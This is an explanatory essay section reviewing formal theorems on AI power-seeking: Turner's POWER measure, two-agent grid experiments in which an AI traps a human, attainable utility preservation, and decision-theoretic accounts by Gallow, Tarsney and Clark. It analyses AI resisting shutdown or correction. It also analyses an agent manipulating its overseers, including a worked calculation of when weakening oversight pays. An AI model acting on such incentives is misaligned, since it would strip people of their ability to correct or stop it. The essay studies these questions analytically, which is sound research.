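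The limit is weak. Suppose there is one off state and a model has a 10% chance of shutting down at each step. By the theorem's formula, a change of size 0.001 can lower the probability that the model ever shuts down by at most 11 percentage points, provided the change is small enough for the theorem to apply. If the chance per step is only 1%, the limit is more than 100 points, which rules out nothing. The size of a change is also the sum of the differences across all states, so slight differences can add up to a large change.

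Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the changes they can prove safe may be too small to be useful in practice. An agent that satisfies their definition could also resist shutdown for a while before giving in. They expect the method to become harder to apply as models improve, because a model that can tell a test from real use will represent the two differently, which makes the change between them larger. But researchers could at least detect this, because they can measure those differences directly.

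## POWER as a measure: two-agent experiments and methods of design

POWER might be a useful tool whether or not the theorems about it tell us much about real AI systems. A program can compute the POWER of every state in a small environment, and those values are meaningful even if one rejects the theorems' counting of shuffled rewards.

Researchers can use POWER to study when one agent's search for power disempowers another, a question that Turner and colleagues left open in 2021 because their model contains only one agent. If engineers can measure power, they can also design AI systems that are penalized for gaining it or rewarded for giving it to people.

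### Power in a game with other players

Under Turner's supervision, Jacob Stavrianos extended POWER to games in 2021. He imagines that you are working on a team project and asks how well you can expect to do by your own standards. You can get the best possible result if your teammates carry out your every wish, but you may get the worst if they sabotage you.

He therefore defines a player's POWER relative to the other players' strategies. For each goal the player might have, he finds the highest average reward it could get by choosing its own action while those strategies stay fixed. The player's POWER is the average of these figures over the possible goals.

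His main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. In these games, the players' POWER adds up to at least c, and the total equals c only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best possible response to the others'.

In a game where two players each lay down a coin, the first gets 1 if the coins match and the second gets 1 if they differ, so the payoffs always sum to c = 1. If both always play heads, the first player has a POWER of 1 because it is already winning, and the second also has a POWER of 1 because it could win by switching to tails. The total is 2. If both choose at random, neither can raise its chance of winning above 1/2, so each has a POWER of 1/2 and the total falls to 1.

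The proof takes a few lines. A player's POWER is the most it could get on average against the others' current strategies, so it is at least the player's actual average payoff. These payoffs add up to c, so total POWER is at least c, and it is higher if any player could do better by changing strategy.

Stavrianos reads this as a sign of what he calls power-scarcity. While players make mistakes, several can have a lot of POWER at once, because each could exploit the others' errors. As they improve, these opportunities disappear, until one player can only gain POWER at another's expense. This fits Turner's earlier informal suggestion that agents won't fight over resources until they are advanced enough.

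People disagreed about whether this result was surprising. One early reader of the post found it obvious that playing better in such a game leaves less for everyone else, though he liked the result more after working through the details. Turner recalled that he didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos first formulated it. He had expected the total to be constant however the players behaved. The formal definition corrected his intuition, but that intuition was about his own formal concept, not about power in the everyday sense.

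The result is a bit odd given the everyday sense of "power". Two beginners at chess both have the power to win, since perfect play would beat either of them, so total POWER is higher when everyone plays badly. Another reader objected that the players are not better off for it and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought the formal result was right and the ordinary intuition wrong. Either answer is defensible, but incompetence raises the total, which matters to anyone using it to measure how well people are doing.

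A more serious limitation is that constant-sum games assume conflict. The open question was when an agent's pursuit of power would harm others, but in these games any gain harms others by definition. The follow-up post *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* places them at one end of a spectrum and games in which all players get the same reward at the other. It hypothesizes, but does not prove, that the scarcity of POWER depends on how well the players' goals agree.

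Shared goals do not guarantee abundant POWER. Stavrianos suspected that if all players have identical rewards, each will have as much POWER as it could in the best case. But suppose two players each get 1 if they both choose A, 1/2 if they both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If both habitually choose B, neither can do better by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 1/2 instead of 1. The claim therefore also requires that the players coordinate well.

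The definition also leaves out a familiar way of gaining power, which is to give up an option. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. The first driver wins by having fewer options, which is awkward for a theory that equates power with keeping options open. Turner mentioned this kind of power but treated it as out of scope. Because the definition takes the other players' strategies as given, it can account for the fact that the other driver now swerves, but not for how the first driver brought that about.

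The work on games uses the measure but not the theorems. Neither the result nor its proof involves orbits, copies of options or any claim about most reward functions.

### A human and an AI on a grid

In *Instrumental convergence* and two earlier posts in the same series, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) moved from single-round games to agents that act over time. They placed two agents, representing a human and a powerful AI, on small grids where each can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put. The agents move simultaneously, and a state consists of both their positions.

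Harris and Suo could not assume that both agents play optimally, because each agent's best policy depends on the other's, and a game can have several equilibria with different values. Instead, they trained the agents in turn. The human learned first, while the AI moved at random, as if it were part of nature. They then froze the human's policy and let the AI learn the best reply to it. This procedure represents the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed.

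They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and average the results to get both agents' POWER in every state. The AI's POWER is based on the value of its best policy, while the human's is based on the value of a policy that was best only until the AI began to optimize.

The first two-agent grid has 3 × 3 cells, which gives 81 combinations of positions. For every combination, each agent gets a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. If the two agents always have the same reward function, it follows from the definitions that their POWER is the same in every state. In this case, the human benefits more from the AI's freedom of movement than from its own. The human's POWER is 0.9206 when the human is in a corner and the AI is in the centre, and 0.9139 when they swap places.

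Harris and Suo then made the two reward functions statistically independent. The POWER of the two agents still had a correlation of about −0.5 across the 81 states, so positions that were good for the AI tended to be bad for the human. They call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default".

They also tested how much agreement would remove the conflict, by giving the agents the same reward function in some draws and independent ones in the rest. The correlation in POWER reached zero when the agents had the same reward function in about 20% of draws. They warn that this figure depends strongly on how they mixed the two cases, so it is not an estimate of how much alignment real systems need.

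*Instrumental convergence* repeats the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 cells, where the two agents have 961 combinations of positions. It compares short-sighted agents with far-sighted ones, and agents that can pass through each other with agents that can't occupy the same cell. The table gives the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's.

| Discount rate | Agents can share a cell | Agents can't share a cell |
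|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

So letting the agents block each other made the conflict milder for short-sighted agents and worse for far-sighted ones. Short-sighted agents both have less POWER when they stand side by side, because each blocks one of the other's moves, so they share an interest in keeping apart. In one pair of states, when the agents could not block each other, the human had a POWER of 0.680 with the AI next to it in the corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction further away. When they could block each other, the figures were 0.640 and 0.651, so the human had more POWER with the AI at the junction.

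In the far-sighted case, the explanation is that the AI can trap the human. The AI's POWER is highest when the human is in the dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze and the AI is two steps from the place where it can shut the human in. The human's POWER is low in the same states. When Harris and Suo varied the discount rate, they were surprised to find that signs of this option appeared rather abruptly somewhere above 0.9.

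The negative correlation itself did not surprise them. Before computing the human's POWER on the small grid, they wrote down which positions should be best for the human if instrumental convergence is true, and the results matched that order. The experiment has some value because the prediction could have failed, and informal arguments don't provide tests like this. But the result also depends heavily on an assumption about rewards.

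The agents on the small grid can pass through each other, but the AI's position still matters to the human because each reward belongs to a combination of their positions. When the AI takes a step, every cell around the human has a new and unrelated reward. In the robot's house, this would mean that being in the library could bring a high reward while somebody else is in the workshop and a low one once they move to the landing.

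If each agent's reward instead depended only on its own position, and the agents could pass through each other, neither would affect the other. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, so the correlation between the two across all combinations of positions would be exactly zero. The "default" misalignment in these experiments therefore comes from giving each agent random preferences about the other's position.

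The dead-end corridor is a more convincing example, because being shut in would leave the human worse off under almost any goal. But the AI's gain probably depends on the same assumption, that its rewards vary with the human's position, which gives it a reason to control that position. If the AI cared only about its own position, the most it could gain is that the human would no longer be in its way.

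The assumption is defensible, but the defense is the same as the informal argument. People care about what others do to their surroundings, and an AI that rearranged the world for its own purposes would change what everyone else could get from it. The experiment assumes this from the start. As with Dreamland and the action log, the result depends on which differences between states matter for the goals.

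The frozen human policy also exaggerates the AI's advantage, since a real person would change plans after noticing that the AI had begun to act with a purpose. In early tests, Harris and Suo found that a human trained beside an AI with fixed moves was easier for the AI to exploit later than one trained beside an AI with random moves. Harris also conceded in a discussion that the definition is not very informative about two roughly equal opponents, as in an ordinary game of chess.

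Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments, wrote up a handful, and say their conclusions are grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation". The results are best read as proof that such effects can occur. They also measure the value of positions, and an agent that knows its goal may have no use for the position with the most POWER, as the detour example in the 2021 paper showed.

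POWER became a working software tool. Gladstone AI, the company Harris co-founded, released it as POWERplay and hoped that a graduate student with some Python could begin to reproduce the experiments within an hour. The software helped Harris and Suo find the corridor trick, which they had not put in deliberately. But it solves the environment for many reward functions, and the number of states multiplies with every added agent. The largest grid in the series has 220 cells, which is modest for one agent, but two agents on it would have 48,400 combinations of positions.

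### A penalty that came before the theorems

The best-known design method associated with this research is attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner proposed it early in his doctoral work to deal with side effects, meaning damage an agent does because nobody thought to forbid it. For example, a factory robot might break expensive equipment that its reward function doesn't account for, and correcting the reward function afterwards wouldn't repair the equipment.

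AUP requires no list of things to protect. The agent gets a set of auxiliary goals besides its task, and pays a penalty whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

AUP reward = task reward − λ × average change in attainable value

For each auxiliary goal, the change is the absolute difference between the best total the agent could get after the action and the best it could get after doing nothing. λ sets how cautious the agent is.

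Suppose a robot with three auxiliary goals can take a short cut that destroys a machine. If it does nothing, it could achieve totals of 8, 5 and 6 on those goals. After the short cut, it could achieve only 2, 5 and 4. The changes are 6, 0 and 2, which average about 2.7, and the penalty is λ times that average. If the short cut is worth 1 extra point on the task and λ is 1, the robot should go the long way round. If λ is 0.3, the penalty is only 0.8 and the robot should take the short cut.

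The auxiliary goals can be random, even though they then contain no information about what the designers want. The idea is that breaking things tends to interfere with many goals at once, so an agent that keeps its ability to pursue random goals will usually keep its ability to pursue the right one. In small gridworlds, Turner found that agents with random auxiliary goals behaved cautiously and still did their task.

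Turner and his co-authors then tried AUP in SafeLife, a set of more complex environments based on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die at each step according to how many live neighbours they have. Small disturbances can spread, so a careless agent can do a lot of damage. He reports that AUP carried over to SafeLife with little overhead and without making the agents worse at their intended task. This is better evidence of practical value than anything the theorems have produced, although SafeLife is still a game.

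However, AUP can't count as a result of the theorems. In his dissertation, Turner says he set out to understand side effects, proposed AUP as a solution, and investigated power-seeking "along the way". AUP's penalty uses the main component of POWER, the best attainable value for many different goals, so POWER seems to have come from AUP rather than the other way around.

The AUP penalty differs from a change in POWER, though. Suppose an action raises what the agent could achieve on one goal by 3 and lowers it by 3 on another. The average doesn't change, so if these were the only two goals, the agent's POWER would stay about the same. AUP averages the absolute values of the changes, which gives 3, and penalizes the agent. An agent under AUP therefore has a reason to avoid gaining power, losing it, or exchanging one kind for another.

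The theorems partly explain why a penalty based on random goals can detect a grab for power. Turner and colleagues note the speculation in the work on AUP that a state's value is strongly correlated across reward functions. Their results on orbits prove a weaker claim. When one state offers more options than another in their sense, a goal chosen at random from an orbit is at least as likely to give the first state the higher value as the lower one. The results don't show that such a penalty protects what people care about, and they didn't lead to a different penalty.

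A later chapter of the dissertation treats side effects as a game between a human and an AI. The AI doesn't know its objective until the human reveals it, and in the meantime it should do whatever gives the best expected performance over the plausible objectives. It should therefore move to a position where the average attainable value is high, which by definition is a position with a lot of POWER, at least relative to those objectives. So a careful assistant that keeps options open for the human may head for the same position as a dangerous agent that keeps them open for itself. The assistant would also have a reason to stay switched on until it gets its instructions, so solving the problem of side effects doesn't solve the problem of power-seeking. Turner writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

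### Accepting correction

An alternative to limiting an agent's power is to make it *corrigible*, or willing to let people correct it. In a blog post, Turner calls an agent corrigible if it lets people change its policy and has no incentive to manipulate them. He asked whether an ordinary reward maximizer could meet this definition.

In a version set in the robot's house, the robot acts for ten steps and gets a reward only for the room it ends in, which can be the library, the workshop or the garage. Its owners are about to correct it so that it will go to the library. On the first step, the robot can disable the correction and then go to any of the three rooms.

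Suppose the reward can depend on whether the owners corrected the robot. The four possible outcomes are then the library after a correction and each of the three rooms without one. If the four rewards differ, the first outcome is best in a quarter of the ways to assign them, and in the other three quarters the robot should disable the correction. With 99 rooms, accepting the correction would be best in only 1% of the assignments. Turner derived these shares from his theorem on multiple options, but in an example this simple you can get them by counting outcomes.

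The analysis also considers robots that would accept any correction. Owners don't know in advance whether they will want the robot in the library, the workshop or the garage, so it should be willing to go to whichever they choose. If the reward depends only on the room, each room has to be at least as good as the other two. All three must therefore have the same reward, and the robot accepts every correction only because it has no preference among them.

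The owners could instead give every corrected outcome a higher reward than every uncorrected one, say 5, 6 and 7 against 1, 2 and 3. The robot then accepts all corrections. But when the owners are happy with the robot and don't plan to correct it, it has a reason to trick them into doing so, because even the worst corrected outcome has a higher reward than the best uncorrected one. These rewards therefore don't produce the robot the owners wanted, which would leave the decision to them.

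Turner concluded that this kind of corrigibility conflicts with the expected-utility preferences that Omohundro had in mind. The utility such an agent assigns to an outcome doesn't change with the situation, but a corrigible robot would have to value the library more when its owners want it there.

This improves on the informal worry that a goal-directed agent will resist correction, because it identifies what has to be given up. But the theorems contribute almost nothing to it, since the conflict follows from comparing a few inequalities, without counting reward functions or computing POWER.

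Turner had also proved it only for this one environment, as he pointed out when a reader suggested a bolder title. If the robot got rewards at all ten steps instead of only the last, its designers could punish it for disabling the correction. Turner regarded that as a crude prohibition rather than a solution. He also noted that he had assumed a fixed correction. If the content of the correction depends on what happens beforehand, it is more likely that some available correction suits the robot's original goal. The robot then has less reason to avoid correction and more reason to steer its owners towards the correction it prefers.

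AUP escapes part of the conflict because its penalty depends on what would happen if the agent did nothing. The robot is penalized for preventing whatever its owners were going to do, whether that was sending it to the library or to the workshop. In another of Turner's small environments, the agent will be shut down after two steps unless it hits a tile that disables the switch. Hitting the tile greatly increases what the agent could achieve compared with doing nothing, so the penalty is heavy and the agent lets the shutdown happen. This works only if doing nothing leads to shutdown almost at once, and Turner did not present it as a general solution. In 2023 he added a note to the post in which he said that its narrow technical claims were correct but had no practical relevance to alignment.

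### Giving people more power

Some researchers want to design AI systems that increase the power of the people they work for. An assistant often doesn't know what someone wants, but it may still be able to help by giving them more options. Much of this work uses *empowerment*, a measure from information theory that is older than POWER. It measures roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what later happens to the agent, without reference to goals. Turner and colleagues cite studies in which agents became helpful when they maximized a human's empowerment and adversarial when they minimized it.

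Unlike empowerment, POWER is an average over possible goals, so somebody has to choose which goals to include. That was a weakness in the argument about what most agents will do, but it can help in designing an assistant, because the designer often has some idea of what people want. The designer can give no weight to goals that treat the thousand identical sheep-counting states of Dreamland as a thousand different opportunities. Turner and colleagues claim that POWER also matches intuition better than empowerment in some simple cases.

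*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) shows that an assistant trained to maximize one person's empowerment can significantly reduce another person's rewards and influence over the environment. The experiments use a set of test environments called Disempower-Grid. Earlier work on assistants had assumed a single human, but many places where people would want such an assistant, such as homes and hospitals, contain several.

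This result is more relevant to the 2021 question than the maze is. The assistant in these experiments has no goal of its own and isn't competing with anyone, yet someone still loses power. That would be hard to guess from the example of the chess robot, which harms people who are in the way of its goal. But Yang and colleagues used empowerment in their experiments, so their finding doesn't depend on Turner's theorems or his measure.

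*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Potham, proposes an objective that combines the long-term power of all the humans concerned in a way that is averse to risk and inequality. A simple sum ranks two people with power 9 and 1 (total 10) above two people with 4.5 each (total 9). If we add the square roots instead, which is one easy way to discourage inequality, the first pair scores 4 and the second about 4.24, so the equal division ranks higher. An assistant with such an objective has less reason to help one patient at another's expense.

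Heitzig and Potham's proposal resembles POWER in considering a wide variety of goals that people might have. Unlike POWER, it allows for social norms and the limits of human rationality, so it doesn't count power that people would never manage to use. Turner and colleagues had made a similar correction when they replaced the optimal policy in their formula with the best one the agent knows. Heitzig and Potham base their objective partly on axioms. They compute it by working backwards from the end of a model of the world, or approximate it by training several agents together, and neither procedure requires counting reward functions.

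The theorems are more relevant as a warning about such designs than as a basis for them. "Soft" maximization means that the AI favours better options without always choosing the best. Turner and Tadepalli's results cover agents that choose in this way, so softness alone doesn't remove the tendency to stay on, and safety has to come from the objective. An AI can make people more powerful only while it is running, which gives it Omohundro's reason to avoid being switched off. But the ability to switch it off is itself a human power, and a good measure of human power would include it. Which consideration is stronger depends on how much weight the objective gives to each, and no theorem about most objectives can settle that for a particular one. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* examines what instrumental goals the objective would probably produce in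 a range of typical situations, and cautiously concludes that the objective might be beneficial.

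## Later formal accounts of instrumental convergence

The theorems about keeping options open all model an agent that moves between states and collects rewards. If the tendency to keep options open is an artifact of that kind of model, it should disappear in a different one. Two philosophers have since rebuilt the informal argument in decision theory, the general theory of rational choice, and reached different conclusions about Bostrom's list.

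### Random desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are unknown to us. A desire function assigns each way things could turn out (a "world") a number for how well it would satisfy her. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

He treats her desires as a random draw that meets three conditions. Her liking for each world has the same expected value. It is as likely to lie a given distance above that value as below it. And how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes another.

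In a single decision, however elaborate, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, even if one would bring her more money or a longer life.

A bias can appear when the agent chooses between three acts. Suppose two of them each lead to a different world for sure, while the third leads to one of two further worlds on a coin toss. For this result, Gallow also assumes that the agent's liking for every world follows the same bell curve. The third act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its two possible worlds, and averages are less often extreme, so it is less likely to be the highest of the three. The third act is best with a probability of about 30%, against 35% for each of the others. If it spread its probability over a great many worlds, its chance of being best would fall towards 25%, which Gallow proves is the minimum for any act in a choice between three.

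So Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, but this hardly supports Bostrom's list. The results of making herself more intelligent are hard to predict, so the bias may even count against her doing so. A plan to exterminate humanity would also leave much to chance, because its outcome would depend on how people responded.

The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia can either keep them and later choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new ones that will make her choose *a*. The three possible results are that she keeps her desires and gets *a*, keeps them and gets *b*, or changes them and gets *a*. If how much she likes each result is drawn from the same distribution, each is the best in a third of cases, so she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

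*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the general claim behind this bias. It argues that dropping a goal doesn't make an agent fail to take the means to a goal it has, because the agent no longer has that goal. One can reply that Sia still has her old desires when she decides whether to change them, and that the change is usually a mistake by the standard of those desires.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, she is equally likely to prefer either the first or any particular one of the others when comparing just those two. But the first is her favourite of all ten only 10% of the time, so she waits with probability 90%.

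This bias doesn't depend on how a rational agent plans ahead, a question philosophers dispute. A "resolute" Sia chooses a whole plan and sticks to it, while a "sophisticated" Sia works out what she will want later and plans around that. In Gallow's example, Sia wants only paperclips, and an infallible predictor has given her 100 if it predicted that she would later hand one back. A resolute Sia hands one back and keeps 99. A sophisticated Sia knows that she would refuse once she had learned the prediction, so she gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning it, then hands one back and ends up with 9. Despite this difference, both kinds of Sia tend to wait for a later prize.

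### Survival and Russian roulette

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement as such. He uses Russian roulette to show that a bias towards more choices is different from a bias towards staying alive. His agent, Sia, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a 1/6 chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again.

Suppose the game lasts at most ten rounds. Sia has eleven plans, from stopping at once to playing every round, and ten of them begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to choose any plan, as he supposes, she has a 91% chance of playing the first round. Her chance of surviving the game is about 47%, although it would be 100% if she stopped at once.

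This is a good objection to equating options with survival, but it depends on treating "alive after three rounds" and "alive after four rounds" as separate things that Sia might want. If she cared only about whether she lived, she would take the safe option whenever she preferred life to death, regardless of the number of plans. Like the sheep-counting states in Dreamland, the extra rounds matter only if she values them differently.

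Gallow defends such detailed worlds because real agents can care about how they get what they want. An agent that loves calculating the digits of π may not want to interrupt the calculation to turn people into raw materials. A model that records only the final number of digits leaves out that possibility.

Gallow's failure to find a bias towards resources is weaker evidence than it may seem, because none of his worked examples contains money or energy that Sia could acquire now and use later. If resources lead to more choices, his third bias favours acquiring them, unless they also leave more to chance. In an online discussion of a draft, he acknowledged that the bias towards more choices can conflict with the bias against leaving things to chance, and that he had no idea which would be stronger in a particular case. He thought the natural objection was to his probability distribution over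 desires, but he wanted critics to say which distribution he should use instead.

### Tarsney's decision trees

Tarsney responds to that challenge by assuming less about the distribution. His agent moves through a decision tree, where some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a *lottery*, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The agent's options at any point are the lotteries it can still obtain. They play a similar role to visit distributions in Turner's model.

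He calls a distribution over utility functions *symmetric* if swapping the utilities of outcomes never makes a function more or less likely. A distribution is *regular* if it doesn't rule out any region of possible utility functions. He also assumes that the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The utilities don't have to be independent or follow a particular distribution.

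A form of power is a convergent goal if agents with random utilities tend to choose whichever of two options offers more of it. Tarsney distinguishes three grades of convergence: *weak* if the agent is at least as likely to choose more power as less, *strict* if it is more likely to choose more, and *absolute* if it chooses more with probability 1. For each grade, the probability claim must hold for every distribution of utilities that meets his conditions.

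He then compares four definitions of power:

| The more powerful option's lotteries | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's, and more | strict |
| surround all of the other's | absolute |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's, and more | weak |
| surround a relabelled copy of the other's | strict |

One set of lotteries surrounds another if the agent can take any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any possible outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. An agent that likes some outcomes more than others can always do better by shifting probability toward the outcomes it prefers, so it chooses the larger set with probability 1.

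The third definition closely resembles Turner's condition that one set of options contain a copy of another, and the proof that uses it also swaps utilities between outcomes. Tarsney calls Turner and colleagues' paper the closest precedent for his positive results.

He also shows why an option that contains a copy of another, plus something more, may be no more likely to be chosen. Suppose one option gives the library, the workshop and being off probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). The other lets the robot choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the library and the workshop turns the first option's lottery into one of the second's, so the second offers more power by the third definition. But a robot that prefers the library takes the first option, and one that prefers the workshop takes the second, so the two options are equally likely to be chosen.

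Turner's condition requires the copy to be exact, a weakness that the fourth definition removes. If one set surrounds a copy of another, it still surrounds it after a small enough change. But no set can surround an option that makes the robot certain to be off, because no lottery can give that outcome a probability above 1. This stronger definition therefore doesn't cover the robot's off switch.

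Tarsney argues that survival is convergent by assuming that a surviving agent could do nothing, and that this would give the same lottery over outcomes as being destroyed. An agent that survives can therefore still get whatever destruction would give it. Tarsney presents the assumption as an idealization. It explains much of his disagreement with Gallow, who allows an idle Sia and a dead one to be in different worlds, so that Sia may prefer either.

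His argument about information is easier to accept. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway, so it loses no options. He thinks the case for resources is weaker, because few resources help with every goal.

### When power doesn't rank the options

The four definitions leave many pairs of options unranked. Tarsney proves that no better definition can fix this, because any convergent goal, even in the weak sense, must leave some options unranked unless we know more about the agent's utilities.

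A version of his example with four outcomes shows why. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

An agent that is easy to please gives three outcomes a utility of 1 and the fourth 0. It can rule out the bad one for an expected utility of 1, while the other option gives at most 5/6. An agent that is hard to please gives one outcome 1 and the other three 0. It gets 1/3 from the first option but 1/2 from the second. Both kinds of agent fit a symmetric distribution, since we haven't said which outcome is the exceptional one. (The distribution has to be regular too, but it can still make either kind of agent almost certain.)

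Gallow assumes that utilities are independent and as likely to lie above the average as below it, which makes the two options equally likely. This result depends on his assumptions, because ignorance about the agent doesn't by itself determine how likely each option is.

In Turner's terms, agents that want to avoid the worst outcome and agents that want to secure the best belong to different orbits, and each orbit favours a different option. POWER can still be calculated for each option, but only after someone chooses a distribution over goals. None of this is in the informal argument, so someone who accepts the chess-robot story might expect more power to attract most agents, without asking which kind of agent they are.

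Tarsney thinks the problem is less serious when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No option can be worth more than that to any agent. Nearly absolute power is worth nearly as much, so the conclusion holds even though absolute power is unrealistic.

Whether an agent should try for absolute power depends partly on how well it can expect to do without trying. Suppose success would give the agent its best outcome, with a utility of 1, and failure has a utility of 0. If it can expect 0.5 without trying, it should try when its chance of success is above 50%, but if it can expect 0.95, it needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be less informative about agents in a world like ours, where nobody can get close to absolute power and pursuing power is risky. They would be more informative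 about an AI system that could overpower everyone else, but decision theory cannot determine whether such a system will exist.

### The same choice in three models

The models make different assumptions about goals, environments and rationality:

| Account | Goals | Environment | Rationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner and colleagues | Discounted rewards for states; all members of an orbit count equally | Finite set of states, which the agent can move through forever | Follows an optimal policy |
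| Gallow | Desires about whole worlds, with independent random values | Any specified decision, in one stage or several | Maximizes expected utility, either by sticking to a plan or by predicting its later choices |
| Tarsney | Utilities of final outcomes, from any symmetric and regular distribution | Any finite decision tree | Maximizes expected utility at every choice |

A far-sighted robot can end up off, in the library or in the workshop. If its liking for each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, all three models give a 2/3 probability that it stays on.

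The accounts disagree about the detour in the appendix to Turner and colleagues' paper, where going north leaves three places within reach and going north-east leaves only two of them. In that paper, the agent takes the shorter north-eastern route with probability 2/3.

In Tarsney's model, utilities belong only to final outcomes, so a delay doesn't reduce utility. The agent has to go north in a third of cases and is indifferent in the rest. Tarsney assumes that it chooses at random when indifferent, so it goes north with probability 2/3. In Gallow's model, worlds can also differ by route. This gives five worlds, three of which are reached by going north, so the agent, Sia, goes north with probability 3/5.

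Changing the model can reverse the prediction. The reward model is the only one in which every agent discounts later rewards, which is an advantage when modelling systems trained with such discounting.

### Human override

Aaron Clark's *The Veto Variable* reaches a conclusion about human control without drawing goals at random. Clark considers an agent that needs time to achieve its goal, while human overseers could switch it off or change the goal. Write X\* for what it could expect to achieve if nobody intervened, v for the probability that somebody does, and L for the average loss if they do. The agent can then expect

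X\* − vL.

If X\* is 100, L is 60 and v is 10%, then X\* − vL is 94. If the overseers become twice as likely to intervene, it falls to 88. Other things equal, the agent is therefore better off if the overseers are less likely to intervene, whatever its goal.

This result covers every goal in a defined class, so objections to counting goals don't apply. But it depends on the agent being "settled", meaning that the agent doesn't expect intervention to reveal anything useful about its goal or catch any of its mistakes. The class also excludes goals that can't be achieved unless people exist and do well. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" under these conditions, and it is, because fewer interruptions are better if interruptions can only do harm.

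An agent could value its overseers' intervention if it expects them to step in mainly when it is going wrong. Clark accepts this and limits the claim accordingly. He conjectures that settled agents are the default, but concedes that current evidence is against this.

Having a reason to weaken oversight doesn't mean that the attempt is worthwhile. Suppose the agent above could run a campaign to make its overseers less watchful. The campaign costs 0.5, and half the time it succeeds and recovers 3 of the 6 points the agent expects to lose. But if the overseers notice and intervene, the agent loses 80 instead of the expected 6. With a 10% chance of that happening, the net gain is

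0.5 × 3 − 0.5 − 0.1 × (80 − 6) = −6.4,

so the agent should leave its overseers alone. With a 1% chance, the net gain is 0.26 and the campaign is worthwhile. The numbers are invented, but they show why Clark concedes to Gallow that the direction of an incentive doesn't predict behaviour without its size.

The paper's more original claim is about an agent that wants people to be well off. Such an agent can't gain by destroying humanity, but it might gain by manipulating its overseers. Clark assumes that about 20,000 people in a population of 8.1 billion are overseers, working at AI laboratories and regulators. If the agent adds up everyone's welfare, these people count for about 2.5 millionths of the total. Even if manipulation destroyed all their welfare, the loss would deter the agent only if it stood to gain less than that fraction of its goal.

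The chess robot example doesn't suggest this consequence, which gives designers a reason not to rely on a goal of total welfare to protect oversight. The argument for it requires several further assumptions, which Clark lists. For instance, manipulation must harm only the overseers, and the most the agent could achieve must be comparable in size to humanity's total welfare. The argument fails if everyone is worse off when the public loses control of AI, or if the agent's goal forbids manipulation outright. The derivation doesn't use the power-seeking theorems, which Clark cites only as support for thinking such incentives are common.

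He also tested whether AI models could derive the first claim. In a pilot, he gave eight models the premises in neutral language, and all eight concluded that possible intervention lowers what the agent can expect to achieve. Only five also concluded that the agent has a reason to make intervention less likely. The other three objected that the premises placed intervention outside the agent's control. After he reworded this premise and collected 79 answers, six of the eight models gave the full argument in most of their answers. A single AI model scored the answers. The test suggests that the conclusion is easy to reach from the premises, but it is not evidence that these models want to weaken oversight.

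### How far the agreement goes

Turner, Gallow and Tarsney agree about shutdown, which shows that the tendency comes from a fact about random preferences, that a larger set of outcomes is more likely to contain the favourite. It doesn't come from rewards, discounting or an endless sequence of states. Turner and Tadepalli's bound for multiple options also gives the same 90% for Gallow's ten prizes and 2/3 for keeping one's desires.

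But the three accounts are not independent evidence about real AI systems, because they all begin by treating the possible outcomes alike. Training that makes some goals far more likely than others would undermine all three. Both philosophers recognize this. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that goals are drawn at random, and Tarsney writes that he has given no reason to think real systems' goals will be anything close to random. Thorstad's objection that shuffled goals don't motivate the actual agent therefore applies to the newer models too.

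The exchange did produce a narrower claim. Omohundro and Bostrom listed survival, resources and several other things together. After the formal work, the case for keeping options open is much stronger than for the other items, but it holds only if the agent doesn't have to give up too much for the extra options and they differ in ways it cares about. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument also needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. The formal models supply one by assuming that agents maximize expected utility or reward. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow's work in their discussion of AI risk and write that the exact force of such arguments "remains under investigation".

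This counts as a result by Carnap's standard, since it corrects the intuition and led to further theorems, including one about what can't be predicted from power. Turner's work deserves part of the credit, since Tarsney adopts its central idea of comparing options under permutations and finds a version that still holds after small changes. Gallow owes it much less. He cites Turner and colleagues mainly for contrast and proves his results from ordinary decision theory, so someone could have found the biases he describes without the theorems. He concludes that learning what desires AI systems will have, if they have any, requires careful empirical work.

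## The theorems in AI risk arguments and their author's later doubts

Gallow and Tarsney assume random goals without claiming that real AI systems have them. But some writing on AI risk uses the power-seeking theorems as evidence of what real systems will do. Turner did this himself before he decided that he had misunderstood the role of reward in training.

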